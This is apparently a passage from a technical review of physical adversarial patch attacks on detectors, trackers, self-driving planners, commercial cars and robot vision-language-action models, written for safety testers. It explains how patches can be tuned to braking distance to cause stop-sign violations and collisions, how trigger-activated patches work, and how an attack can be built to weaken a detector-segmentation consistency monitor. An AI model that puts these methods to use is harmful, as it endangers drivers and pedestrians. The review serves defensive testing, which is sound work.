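Apart from AdvReal, the older patches left recall between 92% and 98% on all three detectors. AdvSerial transferred much better to YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, but on YOLOv12n it was no better than AdvReal. YOLOv12n's attention-based backbone may explain this, though the paper doesn't test that. The table has no row for clean clothing, so the relative drops in recall are unknown.

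T-SEA's effectiveness depends heavily on the surrogate model. In the TriPatch paper, a T-SEA patch apparently made on YOLOv8 reduced YOLOv8 to 12.35 mAP out of 100. In another paper, a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 left YOLOv8n with 95% recall. The two papers use different images and metrics, but those differences are hardly enough to explain the gap.

The AdvSerial results on Faster R-CNN need checking. One table reports 79% success for a patch made on YOLOv2, but the paper's transfer matrix gives at most 29.9% for any patch made on a YOLO detector. The 79% figure may come from a patch optimized on Faster R-CNN.

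In Huang and colleagues' controls, white, grey and random patches hid people from YOLOv2 in 13% to 17% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in about 6%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same kinds of control and places patches on trucks in a driving simulator. The simulator test measures only the detector's output, so it doesn't show whether a car would brake. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that mAP overstates the effect of patches in driving and proposes a safety-based success rate instead.

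### Consecutive frames, trackers and other sensors

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give typical settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* The driving software Baidu Apollo drops an object after six missed frames in a row, and one research tracker drops it after 40. If a patch hides a sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign throughout a given run of six frames is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a run of 40 frames, the chance is 1.5%. Real failures cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, which helps the attacker by making long runs of missed frames more likely.

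AdvSerial's loss therefore covers eight consecutive frames and penalizes a detection more heavily when it ends a long run of misses. The next table shows how the pattern affected four trackers in simulation.

| Tracker | Attack success, clean clothing | Attack success, AdvSerial | Longest loss in frames, clean | Longest loss in frames, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 | 74 |
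| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 | 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend on the detector's boxes, so long gaps in detection break their tracks. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected. It runs no detector and searches each frame for an appearance it has already stored. Such a tracker can't replace a detector, though, because something else has to locate each new pedestrian first.

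Huang and colleagues tested sensor fusion with Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras and earlier frames. The reported attack success rose from 36.01% with clean clothing to 65.84% with AdvSerial, while average precision fell only from 59.97 to 51.91. They say that existing patches are less effective against this detector, which is true of T-SEA and AdvReal, at 36.21% each, but not of an older adversarial T-shirt, which reached 64.61%, almost the same as AdvSerial.

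Lidar or radar gives a vehicle further evidence of an object, since a printed pattern doesn't change the object's distance or shape. How much this helps depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors. Fusion software that requires the camera to confirm an object would still miss a pedestrian the camera fails to detect. A tester should therefore score the fused list of objects as well as the camera's.

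### Stop signs and braking distance

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks on stop-sign detectors change how a car drives. They printed patched signs, filmed them on a road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. A simulator then dropped detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but none made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25 to 35 mph.

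The table shows why the strongest attack failed. It lists how often YOLOv2 detected the sign, with the redesigned patch in the last column.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

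The 71.2% success rate is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign either. Scored the same way, the clean sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the original patch added less than five percentage points.

Which distances matter depends on the brakes. A car at speed *v* that slows at rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

A car at 25 mph (11.2 metres a second) that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², takes a distance *d* of about 10 metres to stop. A perturbation that hides the sign only at closer range than this works too late, because the car has already begun to brake.

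Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to use this information. They optimized the patches only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point of detection. Older attacks sampled apparent sizes uniformly during optimization, but at constant speed a car's camera captures a distant, small sign in many more frames than a near, large one. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled each size *s* with a frequency proportional to 1/*s*², which gives a sign 30 pixels wide four times the weight of one 60 pixels wide.

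With both changes, the stop-sign violation rate rose from 0% to about 70% on average over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. Average success against the detectors rose much less, from 71% to 88% for the YOLOv2 patch and from 41% to 62% for a patch on YOLOv5. A modest gain in an attack's success rate against a detector can make a harmless attack dangerous if the gain falls in the right part of the scale.

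The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. At 35 mph, braking more gently, at 3.4 m/s², increases the braking distance from about 20 to 36 metres. Under these conditions, the original YOLOv5 patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with the settings from Autoware, another driving package.

In a similar test with an adversarial T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The collision table has no results for an ordinary shirt, and a detector with short range might cause collisions without any attack. Most of these patches were also white-box attacks, so the results show how a detector failure can affect a car but don't measure how easily the failure transfers.

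Some newer systems plan a path directly from camera images, without a separate list of detected objects. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on four such planners. On one driving log, the attack had a 100% success rate on all four, but the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent just two extra collisions. The results over all logs are stronger evidence, with one planner's share of dangerously short times to collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8%.

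A patch with a random texture also had a 100% attack success rate on one planner without changing any collision rate. For vehicles, collisions and violations are better measures than attack success rate, which may count harmless changes as successes.

### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition, even though they were made without access to the car's system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether this result held more generally. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards signs with adversarial patches on a rooftop car park. They had recomputed the patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN using three published attacks.

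Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The attack succeeded in all three runs for two combinations and failed in all three for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

Both successes involved stop signs on the same car. One of the successful patches came from an attack with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, while the attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The transfer rates reported between research models therefore did not predict which attack would work on these cars.

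Three of the four cars also stored signs in memory. After the researchers showed a sign for one second and hid it for a minute, the car still reacted when it passed the sign's location. A hiding attack must therefore succeed every time the car could recognize the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If the car has ten independent chances to recognize a sign, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign that the car recognizes 10% of the time on each chance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

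Wang and colleagues recalculated older results to account for such memory. Some hiding attacks had published success rates of about 50% to 90%, but their recalculated rates were 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had access to the detector's weights.

Memory does not explain all the failed attacks, since the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the car that was fooled twice had it. Poor transfer must account for part of the result. The slow speed may also have helped the cars. At the car park's 5 mph limit, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the cars had many more chances to recognize each sign.

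Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every equipped car from the brands involved, though one brand may use different systems in different models.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", and outputs a robot's movements. Early patch attacks on these models increased the error in the output movement. According to *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), these attacks transferred poorly because models encode movements differently.

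Fu and colleagues attack an earlier step, locating the robot's arm in the image. Their patch suppresses the image features of the real arm and imitates them elsewhere, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. With patches made from real-world data and tested in simulation, the failure rate averaged 63.68% across 12 victim models. With the older attacks it was about 18% to 21%, which may include many tasks the robots would have failed anyway. A plain photograph of a robot arm produced a higher failure rate than several of those attacks, so it should be a standard control.

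Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also attack features and try to explain why this transfers. If a linear map converts the surrogate's features into the victim's with a limited error, then

change in victim's features ≥ σ · (change in surrogate's features) − ε.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and ε limits how much the error can change. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 1, a change of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 4 in the victim. But if even one direction that the surrogate uses has no effect on the victim's features, σ is zero and there is no guarantee. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in a victim's features. That supports the idea of shared features but doesn't establish a useful lower bound.

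Public weights create the same risk for vision-language-action models as for Segment Anything. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes patches that an attacker makes on a public model and uses against private versions fine-tuned for other tasks. Its defence relies on the robot's own sense of its position, which a patch can't alter.

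Robot tests also have to cover how a patch's effect varies with time and context. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) computed a patch from only the first part of a task and kept it fixed for the rest. The patch significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a ground robot to test patches that stay harmless until a trigger appears, such as coloured light or a nearby traffic cone. A tester who photographs such a patch without its trigger would miss the attack.

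### Comparing boxes with masks

Chen and colleagues propose to catch attacks by running a detector and an instance segmentation network on the same image and checking whether they agree. A box and a mask match if they overlap enough (an IoU of 0.5, for example) and have the same label. With *M* matches, *D* boxes and *S* masks, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of *M*/*D* and *M*/*S*, which simplifies to

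*C* = 2*M* / (*D* + *S*).

Suppose the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and six match. Then *C* = 12/18, or 0.67. If an attack makes the detector report 40 boxes and only two match, *C* falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The system raises an alarm when *C* drops below a chosen threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on driving images with perturbations of 16/255. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one. The AUC exceeded 0.85 for every pair and 0.95 for most, and reached 0.999 for the best. One of the best pairs, a Faster R-CNN and a Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 backbones, flagged 99.9% of attacked images at 20 frames a second. They do not give the false alarm rate for that figure, and at this speed even a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every five seconds.

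In the main test, the attacker targets only one of the two networks. In another test, the attacker targets both, either by just raising both losses or by also rewarding agreement between the objects the networks propose. The clean scores suggest that the pair was a RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
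| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The alarm relies on a loss of consistency. The last attack caused about half as much of this loss as attacking the detector alone, and still destroyed both outputs. The AUC remained at 0.95 with the largest published weight on agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence works against such an attacker, though they see room to improve the attack's loss function.

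A smaller attack could be harder to detect. If both networks find the same ten objects and an attack removes one pedestrian from the detector's list, *C* is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. If the pedestrian disappears from both lists, *C* is 1. If both lists are empty, *C* is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A check on each object in the vehicle's path would detect a pedestrian missing from one list, but no comparison of these two outputs could detect objects missing from both.

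The researchers also drove a test vehicle towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign but the segmentation network found it, so the system logged an alert. The alert didn't reach the driving software. A deployed system would need a safe way to respond to alerts. If it braked at every alert, an attacker could stop the car by making the two networks disagree.

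### One backbone or several

Running one backbone for detection, segmentation and depth saves memory and computing time, because only the small heads differ. It also gives an attacker a single set of features to disrupt, as the DINOv2 tests by Pulfer and colleagues showed.

Separate backbones offer limited protection. In the BDD100k transfer matrix, networks with backbones from different families still lost about half their score on average. The joint attack in the table above ruined both networks despite their different backbones, so the protection disappears if the attacker has both sets of weights.

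The consistency results seem to favour similar backbones, since those pairs had the best detection rates. Attacks transferred between the two networks but caused different errors in each, so their outputs disagreed. The disagreement helps raise an alarm, but neither output remains usable for driving. A pair with different backbones gives a weaker alarm but may leave the vehicle one output it can use to slow down or pull over.

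The two networks in each of these pairs also shared an architecture but not weights. If both heads shared one backbone, they would receive the same damaged features and might make more similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, so their 99.9% does not justify a shared backbone.

Chen and colleagues, however, cite work in which training one network on several tasks made it harder to attack, along with other work in which adding a vulnerable task made it easier. For a safety-critical function such as finding pedestrians, a second, smaller network with a backbone from another family and different pretraining seems worth the extra computation. The other tasks can share a network. A team should test this arrangement by attacking both networks at once and counting the pedestrians that both miss.

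### Reading a low score and a high one

A low transfer score may only reflect a poor surrogate, and it is even weaker evidence when there are few trials. If an attack fails in all three of its trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. An average can also hide a serious weakness. The 6.67% average for commercial cars included one car whose detector missed stop signs every time two of the patches were used. A safety team should look at the worst result for each function and then run a white-box attack. If that attack does severe damage, the system's safety depends on outsiders not finding a better surrogate, and the team should plan for a closer public model appearing or its own weights leaking.

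A high transfer score is a reason to test the whole vehicle, but it doesn't predict a crash rate. The team should first identify which frames fail and whether the car could still brake in time, then replay those failures, along with clean objects and blank patches, through the tracker, sensor fusion and planner. If the vehicle still behaves safely, the team should optimize the attack for the distances and run lengths that matter to this vehicle and test again, because that step raised the violation rate from 0% to about 70% in simulation. For a full-image perturbation, the team should also establish who could alter the image stream. If nobody plausibly could, the next test should use a printed patch made on the same surrogate.
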